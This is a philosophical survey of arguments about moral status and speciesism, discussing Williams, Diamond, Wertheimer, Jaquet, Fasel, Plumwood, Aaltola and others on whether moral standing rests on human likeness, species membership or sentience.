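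How much this matters depends on which capacity is at issue. If F is rational agency, the consistency version needs only one human who lacks it, such as a day-old baby. Claims that some pig *exceeds* some person are much more doubtful, because they assume a common scale. Suppose a woman cannot answer a stranger's questions but makes her wishes clear to a carer who has known her for twenty years. Testing her alone cannot settle whether she can express a preference, because that depends on whether we count what she can do with the carer's help. To compare her with a pig, we would also have to decide how much help to allow the pig.

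Korsgaard raises a related difficulty in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), although she argues for strong duties to animals. She thinks the argument treats a living thing as a collection of properties, as if taking rationality away from a human would leave something like a dog. A dog is complete without human reason and has its own way of living. A human who cannot reason still has a human body and human needs, and may depend on others for things a dog does for itself. Still, this difference bears mainly on what each needs, and doesn't explain why one's pain should count for less than the other's.

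An extensionist who takes F to be sentience could avoid most of these problems by leaving disabled people out of the argument and saying only that the dog feels pain and that pain matters in our own case. But when asked why F is sentience rather than rationality, the extensionist will probably do what MacClellan does and ask us to imagine having lost our reason. This brings disability back into the argument as a condition that able-minded readers imagine themselves having, and may imagine badly.

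Kittay's alternative makes standing depend on relationships, while McMahan's theory bases it on psychological capacities. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* considers infants with severe cognitive disabilities and infants without family or social support, and finds that neither theory adequately supports the conclusions its own author wants to draw about them. The paper argues that both positions really rest on a deeply held conviction about who must belong to the community of moral equals, and that philosophers would do better to discuss those convictions directly.

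## The case for the human starting point: being human matters in itself

Some philosophers defend that conviction openly. They reject premise 1 of the shared-feature argument, that humans matter only because they have some feature F. They think the child has a claim on us because she is a human being, and that it is a mistake to look for a more basic reason, such as her capacity for pain. On this view a dog can also have a claim on us, and several of these philosophers want us to treat animals much better than we do.

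### Important to us

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of this view in *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture. He begins by denying that there is a cosmic scale on which humans rank high or low. Renaissance writers who praised the dignity of man believed in such a scale, and so did Luther, who thought man wretched but believed God cared a great deal about that wretchedness. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell still half believed in it when he wrote mournfully about our smallness in a vast universe. Without such a scale, humans can be important only from somebody's point of view, and everyone discussing the question is human.

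On Williams's view, favouring humans need only mean believing that they are more important *to us*, not that they are more important than other creatures absolutely. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking what capacities they have.

A critic of speciesism will say that "she's human" is then no better a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that the two have worked differently in practice. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they rarely cited only race or sex. They made false and self-serving claims that black people or women were less intelligent or morally weaker. People who favour humans seldom offer a comparable justification. It is hard to see what humans' unique languages and technology have to do with eating pigs and not people. Williams concedes that a critic could take the lack of a justification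 as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes.

His more important argument is that rationality needs a justification as much as humanity does. Singer thinks that killing a person is especially serious because of mental powers such as self-awareness and rationality. If these powers matter because we value them, then humanity matters too, because we also value it. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, that again assumes the cosmic scale.

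The argument works less well for pain. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that we have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whatever we value. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by pointing out that if such reasons exist, some could be reasons to care about humans as humans. Those reasons would be harder to believe in, because nothing comparable to feeling pain shows that being human is important independently of what humans care about. The biocentrists have the same difficulty with the tree.

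Williams also attacks the ideal observer, a figure utilitarians often use to explain impartiality, who takes in all the suffering in the world and weighs every creature's suffering equally. He thinks that even a few seconds of this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. Singer, whom Grau quotes, replies that the observer would take in pleasures as well as pains, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect such an observer to choose destruction. Grau doubts that the pleasures would be much consolation, and cites the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one small child. But Singer has the stronger argument, because equal consideration does not require anyone to feel what everyone feels. A doctor, for example, can decide fairly which of two patients to treat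 first without sharing the pain of either.

Williams did not mean any of this to excuse cruelty. He regards sympathy for animals as a human disposition, and notes that the dictionary definition of "humane" includes compassion for "the lower animals". But he thinks the only question about animals is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks the same about black people is already prejudiced, since they can speak for themselves. Animals will never be able to, so humans "will always act as their trustees" and cannot avoid this part of the judge's role. Still, we normally check whether a trustee is profiting from the arrangement, and humans profit greatly from animals.

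In the end, he defends loyalty to one's species. He compares it to the loyalty of Basque separatists, who see their cause as ethical even though "Basque" is not an ethical term. He knows that group loyalty also produces lies and violence, and accepts that opponents of speciesism are often right about particular ways of treating animals. Loyalty has limits in ordinary life too. A father may feed his own child before a stranger's, but may not rob the stranger's child to do it. If loyalty to humans works in the same way, it could justify pulling the child from the fire before the dog, but could not by itself justify harming the dog for the child's benefit.

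Jeff McMahan had assumed that Williams would have good arguments against McMahan's view of animals, but in *Bernard Williams: A Reminiscence* he calls Williams's essay "a profound disappointment". McMahan thinks that belonging to the same species can hardly matter more than belonging to the same race, since both are similar biological relations. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* points out that Williams himself had defended human equality on a different basis in a 1962 essay, which relied on the capacities to feel pain and affection. Those capacities are not unique to humans, so an extensionist could apply the earlier argument to dogs as well.

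### Why we do not eat our dead

Singer and Regan ask why we refuse to kill a human for food when we kill animals with the same capacities. In *Eating Meat and Eating People*, Diamond (1978) argues that this is the wrong place to start. We don't eat people who die in car accidents either, though nobody would have to kill or hurt them and the meat might be excellent. Nor do we eat amputated limbs. The exceptions are special rituals and extreme need. People would be distressed to think that others might eat them after death, but Diamond thinks the distress comes from what it is to eat a dead person, so it cannot explain what is wrong with doing it.

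Diamond's own explanation is that a person is not something to eat, and that this is part of what we mean by a human being. Biologists can tell us who belongs to *Homo sapiens*, but the concept we live with comes from practices such as naming each other, holding funerals, and treating birth and sex as serious matters. In Dickens's *Hard Times*, Gradgrind calls a pupil "Girl number twenty". Diamond says he fails to see her as the kind of being one names, which is different from cheating her out of an inheritance, in which she would have an interest. We hold a funeral for a baby who dies at two days old and not for a puppy, and it would be odd to explain this by what the baby could do.

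Williams takes "human being" to be an ordinary term to which an ethical loyalty attaches, while Diamond thinks it is already a moral concept. She thinks it is a mistake to ask which property of humans justifies our duties to them, because having those duties is part of the concept of a human being.

Diamond wrote the essay as a vegetarian, and she says she is attacking Singer's and Regan's arguments, not their perceptions. She shares their horror at how callously people treat animals, but she thinks their arguments leave out what matters. She argues that a vegetarian who objects only to killing and suffering should be happy to eat a lamb that a car has just hit, and that this way of thinking is nowhere near our reasons for not eating people.

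Diamond proposes that we think of an animal as a *fellow creature*, a being that, like us, has its own life to lead and its own death to come. Her example is a poem by Walter de la Mare about a titmouse, "this tiny son of life", which comes out of the air to feed and then flies off into "Time's enormous Nought". No biologist could discover that the bird is a fellow creature, because the phrase expresses a relation to it that draws on how we think of human lives. People who think this way may feed birds in winter out of something like charity, or give a hunted animal a sporting chance out of something like fairness. Many of them eat animals, but they cannot treat an animal as a mere stage in the production of meat. Diamond has a friend who raises his own pigs and butchers them with his children's help, and she thinks this is very different from taking a chicken breast out of a supermarket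 freezer.

This also extends moral concepts from humans to animals, but it works through imagination, and no one has to find a shared feature first. For example, we give pets names, let them into our houses and talk to them, and so give them part of the character of a person. Nothing about their capacities obliges us to do this, since a pig we fatten for the table may be just as clever.

Diamond sees that a slave society also teaches people, through its practices, what a slave is. She asks us to imagine a hard-headed slaveholder whose dying neighbour frees his slaves. The slaveholder might think the neighbour foolish, but not mad, as he would if the neighbour had freed his cows. Diamond concludes that the slaveholder already recognises slaves as human beings and is withholding part of what goes with that recognition. She compares him with George Orwell, who went to Spain to shoot Fascists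 but could not shoot one who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. These are good examples, but they depend on what strikes people as mad, and that changes; people now free cows and run sanctuaries for them.

McMahan defends moral individualism against Diamond. He admits, in a passage that Grau quotes, that a moral individualist will struggle to justify treating human and animal corpses so differently. But he asks whether this conflict counts against the theory or against the practices. He also argues that being a fellow creature must mean either having certain capacities or standing in some special relationship to us. He concludes that none of these appeals to a shared human life gives us a reason to treat an animal worse than a human whose capacities and potential are no higher.

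Diamond need not disagree on that last point. A corpse has no interests, so our treatment of the dead shows that our idea of a human being involves more than interests, but it does not show that a living pig's pain counts for less than a living person's. She has a strong case against the claim that capacities explain everything about how we treat each other. Her essay would be a poor defence of how we treat pigs, though she did not intend it as a defence.

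### Identifying oneself as human

Kieran Setiya puts humans first more plainly than Diamond does. In *Humanism* (2018), he argues that we have reason to care about human beings that does not apply to other animals, and that humans have rights against us that other animals lack. In his view, being human is itself what matters, so people born with severe cognitive disabilities have the same worth as everyone else.

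In *Slandering Speciesism*, Roger Wertheimer defends the weaker claim that being human is *sufficient* for our moral status, and he denies that anybody ever thought it necessary. A vegan can accept this claim because it isn't about animals. Wertheimer complains that critics of speciesism switch between his claim and the claim that humans are superior, and he counts five different descriptions of the view within fourteen paragraphs of one of Singer's essays. If he is right, the human is a starting case rather than a standard, because a creature quite unlike us might have moral status for some other reason.

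Wertheimer's justification starts from the golden rule. "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you" does not specify who the others are. People who reason about what to do begin with themselves and generalise, so they need some category that includes both them and others. He argues that it has to be the category that most deeply defines what they are, and that this is their species. Race explains very little about anyone, while human biology shapes our senses, sexuality and sympathies. He suggests that even our concept of red is roughly the concept of what looks red to a normal human in normal circumstances. He thinks humans are bound to each other because they are all human, not because of any admirable property they have.

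Being human may explain more about a woman than being sentient does, but it is hard to derive an obligation from that. If she asks why nobody should burn her, the fact that it would hurt seems more relevant than her species, and burning would hurt a dog too. Wertheimer does not claim to have proved his principle. He thinks a belief so widely held is probably true until someone finds a sound objection. His argument resembles Curtis and Vehmas's appeal to certainty and is open to the same doubt about what the believers stand to gain.

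Wertheimer has an unusual answer to the comparison with racism. The racial belief that strictly corresponds to his own is that belonging to one's race is enough to make someone one's moral equal, but not necessary. That belief is harmless, since it follows from the equality of all humans. Racism becomes vicious when people add that outsiders count for little. Likewise, Wertheimer's principle is harmless until somebody adds that animals count for little, and that addition would need its own defence. Setiya tries to defend a more moderate addition, but Wertheimer's principle alone does not justify it.

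### Whether species can justify anything

*Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* (Jaquet 2024) distinguishes direct defences of favouring humans, which appeal to species itself, from indirect ones, which appeal to something associated with being human, such as rationality. Jaquet's new argument against indirect defences depends on the principle that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that same feature.

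Jaquet illustrates the point with a planet where some aliens are hairy and others bald, and where all the hairy ones are happy and all the bald ones wretched. If the interests of the sad count for more, it is right to favour bald aliens because they are sad. Someone who favours them because they are bald is still a racist, even though he helps exactly the same individuals. Similarly, if rationality is what matters, it can justify favouring rational beings for their rationality, but not favouring humans for being human. Jaquet thinks the evidence so far suggests that most people favour humans for being human.

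Unlike the argument from marginal cases, this one doesn't require finding a human who lacks the feature or an animal that has it. It therefore works against Carl Cohen, who held that all humans have a rational essence, which no experiment could detect. But Cohen could agree to favour beings with a rational essence simply because they have one, and animals would be no better off. Jaquet admits this, but replies that the idea of a rational essence seems attractive mainly because it fits our feeling that humans matter more, and that this feeling is a response to species.

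The argument does not apply to Williams, Diamond or Wertheimer, because none of them justifies favouring humans by some other feature. Against direct defences, Jaquet relies on two older arguments. One uses an image from Richard Dawkins, in which a man holds his father's hand, the father holds the grandfather's, and so on back to the ancestor we share with chimpanzees and then forward to a living chimpanzee. No human son in the chain obviously has a non-human father, so Jaquet concludes that the boundary of our species is arbitrary and cannot decide who counts. But the chain could continue back to ancestors that felt nothing, and the first sentient animal would probably be just as hard to find, so the same reasoning may also rule out using sentience to decide who counts.

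The other argument is that species is a biological property, like skin colour or number of legs, and that such properties never matter morally in themselves. Grau replies that when people say being human matters, they are using an everyday concept rather than a taxonomist's, one that is much older than genetics and already has moral content. Savulescu asks us to imagine finding out that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he takes this to show that species doesn't matter to us. Grau thinks it shows only that the scientific concept doesn't matter to us, because we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human.

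That seems the right reaction to the case. But if the silicon neighbours count as human, it must be because of how they live, talk and suffer, or because of the lives we have shared with them, and other beings could in principle have all of these. The more the everyday concept of a human departs from biology, the harder it is to say that human standing rests only on things that other beings could not have.

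### Human rights and human rank

Lawyers and philosophers usually describe human rights as rights that people have simply because they are human, and many of them explain this by human dignity. In *Rethinking Human Rights for a More Than Human World*, the political philosopher Will Kymlicka criticises a traditional way of defining that dignity, on which things and animals have a price while only humans have dignity, or intrinsic worth. He calls this supremacist because it establishes what humans are worth by placing them above animals. In an earlier article, *Human Rights without Human Supremacism* (2018), he pointed out that other defenders of human rights had avoided this ranking by basing those rights on bodily vulnerability, which animals share.

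Kymlicka's charge applies to people who first define dignity as what raises humans above animals and then offer it as the reason animals have no rights. It does not apply to Williams, who thinks there is no scale to rank anyone on, or to Wertheimer's claim that being human is sufficient for moral status.

The legal scholar Raffael Fasel wants to protect the equality of all humans without reserving rights for them. In *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach* (2025), he proposes that the law give animals rights according to their species, whatever the capacities of each animal. A pig with brain damage would keep the rights of a pig, just as a person with brain damage keeps the rights of a human. Fasel contrasts this approach with two others. "Aristocracy" gives fundamental rights only to humans, and so excludes the many animals with similar interests. "Meritocracy" bases these rights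 on individual capacities, and so endangers the humans who have the fewest.

Sentience may seem a simpler basis for moral status, since it covers pigs and nearly all humans. Fasel objects that it leaves some humans out, and it does exclude the permanently unconscious patient in MacClellan's thought experiment. He also doubts that sentience is all-or-nothing, as it would need to be to support equality. Cochrane (2026) defends sentience against Fasel in *In defence of sentient rights*, though he praises Fasel's book.

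The choice of rights for pigs will presumably depend on what pigs are typically like. The law would then treat an individual pig according to its species for reasons to do with capacities, which Jaquet's principle seems to forbid. Jaquet lets people use one feature as a stand-in for another, but only if they stop doing so in cases where the first is present without the second, and Fasel wants the brain-damaged pig to keep its rights. Fasel's best reply is that his solution is a practical one, meant to stop anybody's rights from depending on a test of their abilities.

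Maneesha Deckha, another legal scholar, charges Fasel with a "human-first mindset" that reinforces the privileges humans already have. Fasel answers that his general theory puts no species first. His book discusses how human rights might have priority for a time, but he argues that this is not problematically anthropocentric. The first part of his answer is convincing, because a rule that assigns rights by species can give pigs whatever rights its makers choose. The temporary priority is more worrying, since humans would presumably decide when it ends. *Escaping Species Hierarchy*, a reply to Fasel on the IACL-AIDC Blog, raises the same difficulty about the whole approach. If some species get more rights than others, a hierarchy seems to return, and humans may already stand well above other species because they hand out the rights.

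### Intelligent aliens

In Nautilus, Singer explains that he uses the film *E.T.* to make his students reconsider their speciesism. E.T. is not human, but he gets homesick and shows more compassion for other species than most humans do. Students who think it would be wrong to hurt him cannot also think that only humans have rights. This is a good argument against making humanity a necessary condition for having rights. It does not work against Wertheimer, who says that people have always been able to imagine non-humans they would accept as equals, such as the drinkers in the *Star Wars* cantina.

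Wertheimer thinks that aliens who could make agreements with us and keep them would have claims on us because they would literally make such claims. If they cared about their own infants and disabled members as we do about ours, we would have to treat those infants and disabled members as equals too. So his view also gives full standing to non-humans who can make claims and to those they care for. But an alien infant who is the last of its kind cannot promise anything, and no adult of its species is left to speak for it. Wertheimer could still feel sorry for it, as he does for his dogs, but he has given no reason to treat it as our equal, even though on his view a human orphan in the same position would have full standing from birth.

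Fasel's approach applies easily to aliens, since they would presumably belong to a species, and he has extended it to robots. In *Robot Rights without Human Frights* (2025), he proposes that if intelligent robots are to have legal rights, they should have them as members of a "quasi-species". This is a group without a biological species whose members resemble each other more than they resemble anything else, and which cannot be divided further. A robot that was the only one of its design might be a group of one, and assigning rights by group would then be hard to distinguish from assigning them by individual.

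For Diamond, much would depend on whether we could come to see the alien as a companion in life and death. She admits she has nothing to say to someone who feels no fellowship with animals. She thinks Singer has the same problem, since his principle is supposed to give reasons even to a Martian, but a being without human sympathies would find it comically unpersuasive. People might therefore take a long time to recognize the faceless creature that feels pain. But Diamond also describes how a sense of fellowship can grow. She had thought that people could be friends with titmice but not with hippopotamuses, until she saw films of whales with their Greenpeace rescuers and decided her view had been too narrow.

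Williams uses imagined aliens to test loyalty to humanity. If intelligent visitors arrived, he says, anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them would have badly underestimated the problem, because the visitors could answer back. He then imagines benevolent visitors who run peaceful societies and offer to remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, painlessly and for our own good. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist in the name of humanity. He thinks collaborators who gave up every human loyalty might even have to accept our destruction if the visitors concluded that the universe would be better without us, and that the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

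The visitors could ask each other the same question. If they farmed us for food, loyalty to our species would give us a reason to fight them, but it would give them no reason to stop. One of them might admit that it hurts us and dismiss the pain because we are only human. Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights then, which is sensible advice for people about to be eaten. But most of us would also think that the visitors were wronging us, and explaining why would take a reason that applied to them as well, such as the fact that it hurts.

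## The objection that likeness to humans is the wrong test

A woman whom the visitors were about to eat could tell them that it would hurt her just as it would hurt them. Some environmental and feminist philosophers think this plea concedes too much, because she bases her appeal for mercy on what she shares with those in power. The political theorist John Rodman (1977), in *The Liberation of Nature?*, made this objection to two early attempts to extend moral concern. These were Singer's *Animal Liberation*, published two years earlier, and the law professor Christopher Stone's proposal to give legal rights to forests and rivers.

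### Sentientism and defective people

Rodman called Singer's position "a kind of zoöcentric sentientism". "Zoöcentric" means centred on animals, and "sentientism" was presumably modelled on "racism" and "sexism". Many philosophers now use "sentientism" neutrally, for the view that sentience gives a being moral standing, but Rodman used it to accuse Singer of repeating a mistake Singer had found in others. In Rodman's view, Singer had moved the boundary of moral concern without asking whether there should be one, and had left everything outside it in "thinghood", with no value except as a resource for "an elite of sentient beings".

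In a chapter on environmental management, Spitz and Trudinger quote Rodman as saying that he has only to stand in a clear-cut forest or on a strip-mined hillside to feel uneasy with an assumption like Singer's, that our actions can affect the welfare only of sentient animals. A sentientist could explain some of this unease by the loss of the animals that lived there, but not all of it, since most people would still feel uneasy if someone had first moved every animal to an equally good forest. Jamieson (1998) gives a better answer in *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic*. He thinks that the value of a forest depends in the end on sentient beings, but that they can value it for itself and not only for its timber. The forest is then more than a resource, even if nobody can wrong it. This would not have satisfied Rodman, because on Jamieson's view a forest that no one cared about would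 still be a mere thing.

Rodman also thought that extensionism demeans the beings it admits. Stone had suggested that courts appoint guardians for natural objects, as they do for people who can no longer manage their own affairs. Singer had compared animals with infants and brain-damaged humans to show that his opponents were inconsistent. Rodman took these comparisons as descriptions of animals and nature. Animals seemed to him to be entering the moral community as imbeciles, and the wilderness as a patient in a vegetative state, so both were raised to the human level but only as inferior humans. He compared this to regarding women as defective men, or humans as defective sea mammals who lack sonar and need dolphins to rescue them.

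An adult dolphin can find fish in murky water by listening for echoes. Someone who says that it is as clever as a four-year-old child may be right about how it does on some test, but has described a competent adult of one species as an immature member of another. Singer's main argument doesn't need this comparison. It needs only the premise that the dolphin can suffer, which doesn't imply that the dolphin is a deficient human.

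Katz (2002) reports in *The Liberation of Humanity and Nature* that Rodman's own symbol of liberation was the freeing of captive dolphins. Katz tries to explain what liberating nature could mean without deciding which characteristic gives a being moral standing, and proposes that it means freedom from human interference. On this view, a cliff that climbers have left alone is freer than one they have hammered metal bolts into, although no rock is conscious or alive. He argues that we can see this without knowing what nature is like in itself, just as we can oppose forced labour without a theory of what human beings essentially are.

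Katz admits that this argument rests on an analogy with human liberation, so he also starts from the human case, although he doesn't require the cliff to resemble a human. His rule, "do not interfere", is harder to apply to animals that already depend on people. A dolphin that has taken fish from a bucket for years may starve in the open sea. Its rescuers can't learn from the rule what it needs or what it can still do for itself, so they have to find out.

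### Minds that do not fit on one scale

In *Intentional Recognition and Reductive Rationality*, the Australian philosopher Val Plumwood (1998) traces the problem to how Western philosophers think about minds. She argues that Descartes chose consciousness as the test, and treated it as either present or absent, in order to exclude all non-humans. Many of his successors rejected the exclusion but kept the test, and now rank species by how much consciousness they have. Plumwood compares this ranking to the Great Chain of Being, an old picture of the universe in which the more rational kinds of being stand higher. Humans rank highest in the new version too, and she thinks this is because the people who drew it up used a trait they believed defined them.

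Plumwood would rather look at several marks of mind, starting with intentionality. Philosophers use this word for the way a mental state is directed at something, as a wish is directed at the thing wished for. She applies it much more widely, for example to a cherry tree's striving towards growth. She also mentions sensitivities that work by pheromones, sonar and pollen. These are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them, and none is a greater or lesser degree of some human ability. To show how little sense some rankings make, she suggests trying to rank yourself against a mountain.

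Plumwood calls her position "weak panpsychism", the thesis that elements of mind are widespread in nature. She claims that mountains show some mindlike qualities, not that they have minds. She rejects strong panpsychism, the thesis that something close to human consciousness is everywhere, because it extends Descartes's idea of mind to all of nature instead of replacing it.

Her article answers the philosopher John Andrews, who had read her as making intentionality the new criterion of moral worth. She replies that this would repeat the old mistake. A swindler who works out what you think he is thinking has more complicated thoughts than an honest person, and isn't worth more for it. If mental complexity does not rank one human above another, it is hard to see why it should rank humans above everything else. Singer had argued in much the same way from the clever person's headache. (Plumwood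 also calls extensionism an enlarged form of egoism, which is a charge about the people doing the extending.)

She compares extensionism with colonial thinking that values Aboriginal people only as far as they resemble white people. One of her examples is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who ranked dogs highest among animals on the scale of mind because their long association with humans has civilised them. But she doesn't recommend valuing beings for their difference instead. Someone who hated himself might value others only as far as they differed from him, and he would still be measuring everyone against himself. She thinks a better judgment would consider both likeness and difference, along with criteria unrelated to either.

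Someone who defends sentience as the test for moral status can accept most of this objection. We can ask whether a bat feels pain without treating its sonar as a dim version of human sight, and saying that it does feel pain doesn't place it in a hierarchy. Descartes's reasons for choosing consciousness also matter little, since Bentham used a closely related idea to extend moral concern to animals.

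Plumwood's wider notion of mind has the opposite weakness, because it covers much that we seem unable to harm. She distinguishes calling a mountain "brooding", which reports our own mood, from saying that it is preparing to erupt, which is true or false whatever our mood. But even if a mountain is preparing to erupt, it doesn't follow that anything could be bad for it. She can answer that she never offered a test of moral standing. She wants us to arrange our lives so that we seldom have to rank beings, as a good health service tries to keep triage rare, and to settle unavoidable conflicts case by case. But a farmer deciding whether to poison the rats in a barn still has to know what the poison does to them and whether that matters.

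Her best argument concerns evidence. She says that whether there is "someone there" in an adult pig, or in a five-day-old baby, depends partly on the attitude we choose, because no set of observations can settle the question. Stated so broadly, this seems wrong, since choosing to treat the mechanical toy dog as someone would not make it feel pain. But attitudes do affect what observers find. Following Anthony Weston, another environmental philosopher, she points out that people who deny that a being has a rich life may then impoverish that life and cite the result as proof. A farmer who keeps a hen in a bare cage will not see her scratch for food or raise chicks, and may conclude that hens do very little.

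### On whose terms

The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon had found a similar pattern in the treatment of women. In *Feminism Unmodified* (1987), she argued that American law let women seek equality either by showing that they were the same as men or by asking for special treatment because they were different. Both approaches used men as the standard. In 1976, for instance, the Supreme Court allowed an employer to exclude pregnancy from its disability insurance. The judges reasoned that the plan covered the same risks for both sexes, but this was true only of risks that men also faced.

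MacKinnon (2004), in *Of Mice and Men*, asks why animals should have to be like people before people will leave them alone. She is sceptical even of the appeal to feeling, because nobody doubted that women could feel, and people often held this against them as the mark of a lower, more bodily nature. *Animals Unmodified* (Bryant, 2006), whose title echoes MacKinnon's *Feminism Unmodified*, takes up the problem of similarity in animal law. Deckha (2006), in *The Salience of Species Difference For Feminist Theory*, finds that people talk about species difference much as they have talked about gender and race, and questions why one should have to be human to qualify for justice.

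MacKinnon herself argues from likeness, moving from how men have treated women to how humans treat animals. But she compares two forms of subordination, not the abilities of women and animals, which avoids much of what Rodman objected to. The comparison is limited, though, because women could and did say what equality on their own terms would be, while other people have to work that out for animals. Lee Hall, a lawyer who writes about MacKinnon's essay, notes that animals are unaware of the legal arguments about them, which makes their advocates especially likely to settle for paternalistic charity.

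The pregnancy case also shows how much an extensionist can concede. The employer was wrong to count only the needs that women shared with men, because a need can matter even if no man has it. Singer's principle of equal consideration allows for this. A sow wants to build a nest before she gives birth, and few women do. If being unable to build one distresses her, her distress counts, whether or not any human has felt the same urge. Her standing still depends on something she shares with us, but what is good or bad for her depends on what pigs are like.

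Kelly Oliver, a philosopher who draws on recent French thought, thinks the more basic problem is the category "animal" itself. In *Animal Lessons* (2009) she argues that debates over which capacities animals share with us leave the division between human and animal in place. The same word still covers whales and worms, and still marks the beings people feel free to use. A campaign that wins rights for chimpanzees because they resemble us may therefore place them on the human side of the division without changing anything for pigs. Oliver doesn't think celebrating difference is enough either, and turns to how humans and animals respond to each other.

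McKenna applies this dissatisfaction to a practical question, whether humans should eat animals. She draws on five ecofeminists, who connect the domination of women with that of nature: Plumwood, Carol Adams, Lori Gruen, A. Breeze Harper and Lisa Kemmerer. They disagree about diet. McKenna herself proposes a pluralist approach. She would judge cases in context, starting from the view that humans are continuous with the rest of life and depend on it.

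Human exceptionalism may enter an argument for veganism because extensionists take the exemption from being food that humans claim for themselves and offer it to other animals without questioning it. Plumwood, who survived a crocodile attack in 1985, admired traditions that picture nature as an exchange of gifts in which everyone eats and is eventually eaten. In that picture, being food is no disgrace. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that edible beings deserve no respect. But an extensionist can accept that crocodiles may eat people and still object to pig farms, where pigs suffer, die young and get very little in exchange. The shared-feature argument also denies that humans are exceptional in having F.

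### Attention before any criterion

If every criterion for moral status favours whoever drew it up, one alternative is to use no criterion at all. Philosophers had proposed reason, sentience or life as the feature that makes a being "morally considerable". In *Moral Considerability and Universal Consideration* (1993), the environmental philosopher Thomas Birch proposed that they stop searching for such a feature and give consideration to everything.

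Birch used "consideration" to mean attending to a thing in order to find out what obligations, if any, we have towards it. This doesn't require thinking highly of the thing, since a person might give a pebble her full attention and conclude that she owes it nothing. Birch pointed out that anyone who asks whether a beetle has standing must already have attended to the beetle, so consideration comes before the criterion that is supposed to decide who gets it. He wanted to keep the question of who has standing open because people have repeatedly thought they knew where the boundary lay and later found that they had left someone out. He also thought that a criterion creates an "elite club" whose members profit from exploiting everyone else.

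Birch would have kept the results of existing work on reason, sentience and life as rules for everyday dealings with familiar kinds of beings. Someone following his advice could still assume that dogs feel pain and that pebbles don't, while remaining ready to learn otherwise. The proposal works as a rule against deciding that a thing is beneath notice before looking at it, even though nobody could attend to each pebble on a beach.

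However, after looking closely at an animal, we still have to decide how to treat it. Suppose two people examine the same beetle with equal care but disagree about whether it is permissible to crush it. To settle their disagreement, they would have to say which of the beetle's features matter morally. They might mention its nerves or the way it guards an injured leg, and they would then be relying on one or more criteria. Birch can accept this if they treat the criteria as provisional, but he can't claim that attention alone tells us what we owe other beings.

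### The starving horse

The philosopher Elisa Aaltola (2002), in *‘Other Animal Ethics’ and the Demand for Difference*, makes the fullest reply to this family of views. She directs it mainly at followers of Heidegger and of the French post-structuralists, whom she calls "other animal ethicists" because they want us to respect animals as *others*. Though they differ among themselves, she finds that they share the view that all beings belong to one world and each exists in it in its own way. They think humans can appreciate this, and that when they do, they will stop trying to master other beings and "let them be", in an attitude of awe or wonder. One of these philosophers, Frank Schalow, says that we should protect animals from cruelty because of the differences between them and us.

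Aaltola asks why belonging to one world should produce any wonder. She imagines bank robbers holding five hostages of different ages and races. The hostages know they are all in the same situation and that what each does affects the rest, but this doesn't make them gaze at one another in wonder. We also depend on the bacteria in our bodies, and usually care about them only because we need them.

Aaltola describes a mistreated horse starving in a field and asks what someone who sees it should do. The philosophers she is criticizing appear to advise marvelling at the horse and letting it be. Taken literally, that means leaving it to die. If they mean that we should nurse the horse back to health and then let it be, they need to explain why nursing it is allowed. Stopping the farmer who mistreats it would also be a failure to let him be, since he too has his own way of existing. Some of these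 philosophers speak of compassion, but they don't say what compassion would lead us to do. Aaltola agrees with Tim Hayward, who said that the openness Birch recommends is "too indeterminate to be action guiding".

This may be slightly unfair to Heidegger's followers, who could answer that letting something be is not the same as ignoring it. Letting a horse be a horse would then include feeding it, because a starving horse can hardly live as horses do. The reply helps, but it relies on knowing what is good for horses, so it gives up the idea that wonder is enough.

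It also runs into Aaltola's objection about scope. A vet who treats a neglected horse for worms will kill the worms, which are at least as different from us as the horse is. If awe is due to every being, the vet has no more reason to favour the horse than the worms. She might say that the horse suffers while the worms, as far as anyone can tell, do not, but that makes sentience the criterion and draws the kind of boundary these philosophers wanted to abolish. Aaltola thinks they face this choice everywhere. They can adopt a criterion, which means asking for likeness again, or they can do without one and accept that there is no moral difference between a dog, a bacterium and a rock. Aaltola notes that one of them, Jim Cheney, does recommend ethical regard for rocks, which is consistent with rejecting any criterion.

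Aaltola also objects to the word "difference" because it doesn't describe the animal. It applies equally to a horse and a teapot, since both are different from a human. Someone who values the horse as different needn't notice that it is hungry, or even that it is a horse. Aaltola thinks this explains how Carleton Dallery could praise the circus as a place to see animals in their otherness, while other writers in the same tradition despised pets as animals that had lost their true nature. Circus spectators can appreciate an elephant's difference without considering its welfare.

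Her last argument is about knowledge. If we should not understand animals through human concepts, she sees only three options. We could try to see them from no point of view, which is impossible. We could give up on understanding them and marvel from a distance, as she thinks her opponents do. Or we could look for common ground, as trainers and many ethologists (scientists who study animal behaviour) do when they spend long periods with their animals. These people typically describe animals as having emotions, making plans and communicating. She says that dismissing all this as sentimental projection brings back the traditional view that humans and animals are completely distinct, which the critics had set out to attack.

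To help the horse, a passer-by needs both common ground with it and knowledge of how it differs from her. She understands why it needs food because she has been hungry herself, and without that common ground she would have no idea that anything was wrong. But she has to learn from horses, or from people who know them, to bring hay rather than the food she would eat. She may also learn that horses suffer from being alone, and that the field is therefore a bad place for this one even with plenty of grass in it.

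### Starting with humans and measuring by them

Aaltola's reply is very effective against anyone who bases respect on difference. It is less effective against Plumwood, who had already said that valuing others only for their difference keeps the self at the centre, and who wanted both likeness and difference to count. Aaltola's own position is close to this. She says we must respect the ways in which a dog's world differs from a pigeon's, and she calls it ridiculous to demand that animals resemble us in arbitrary ways, such as having thumbs or composing symphonies. The likeness that matters to her is that there is something it is like to be the animal, so it has a point of view on the world.

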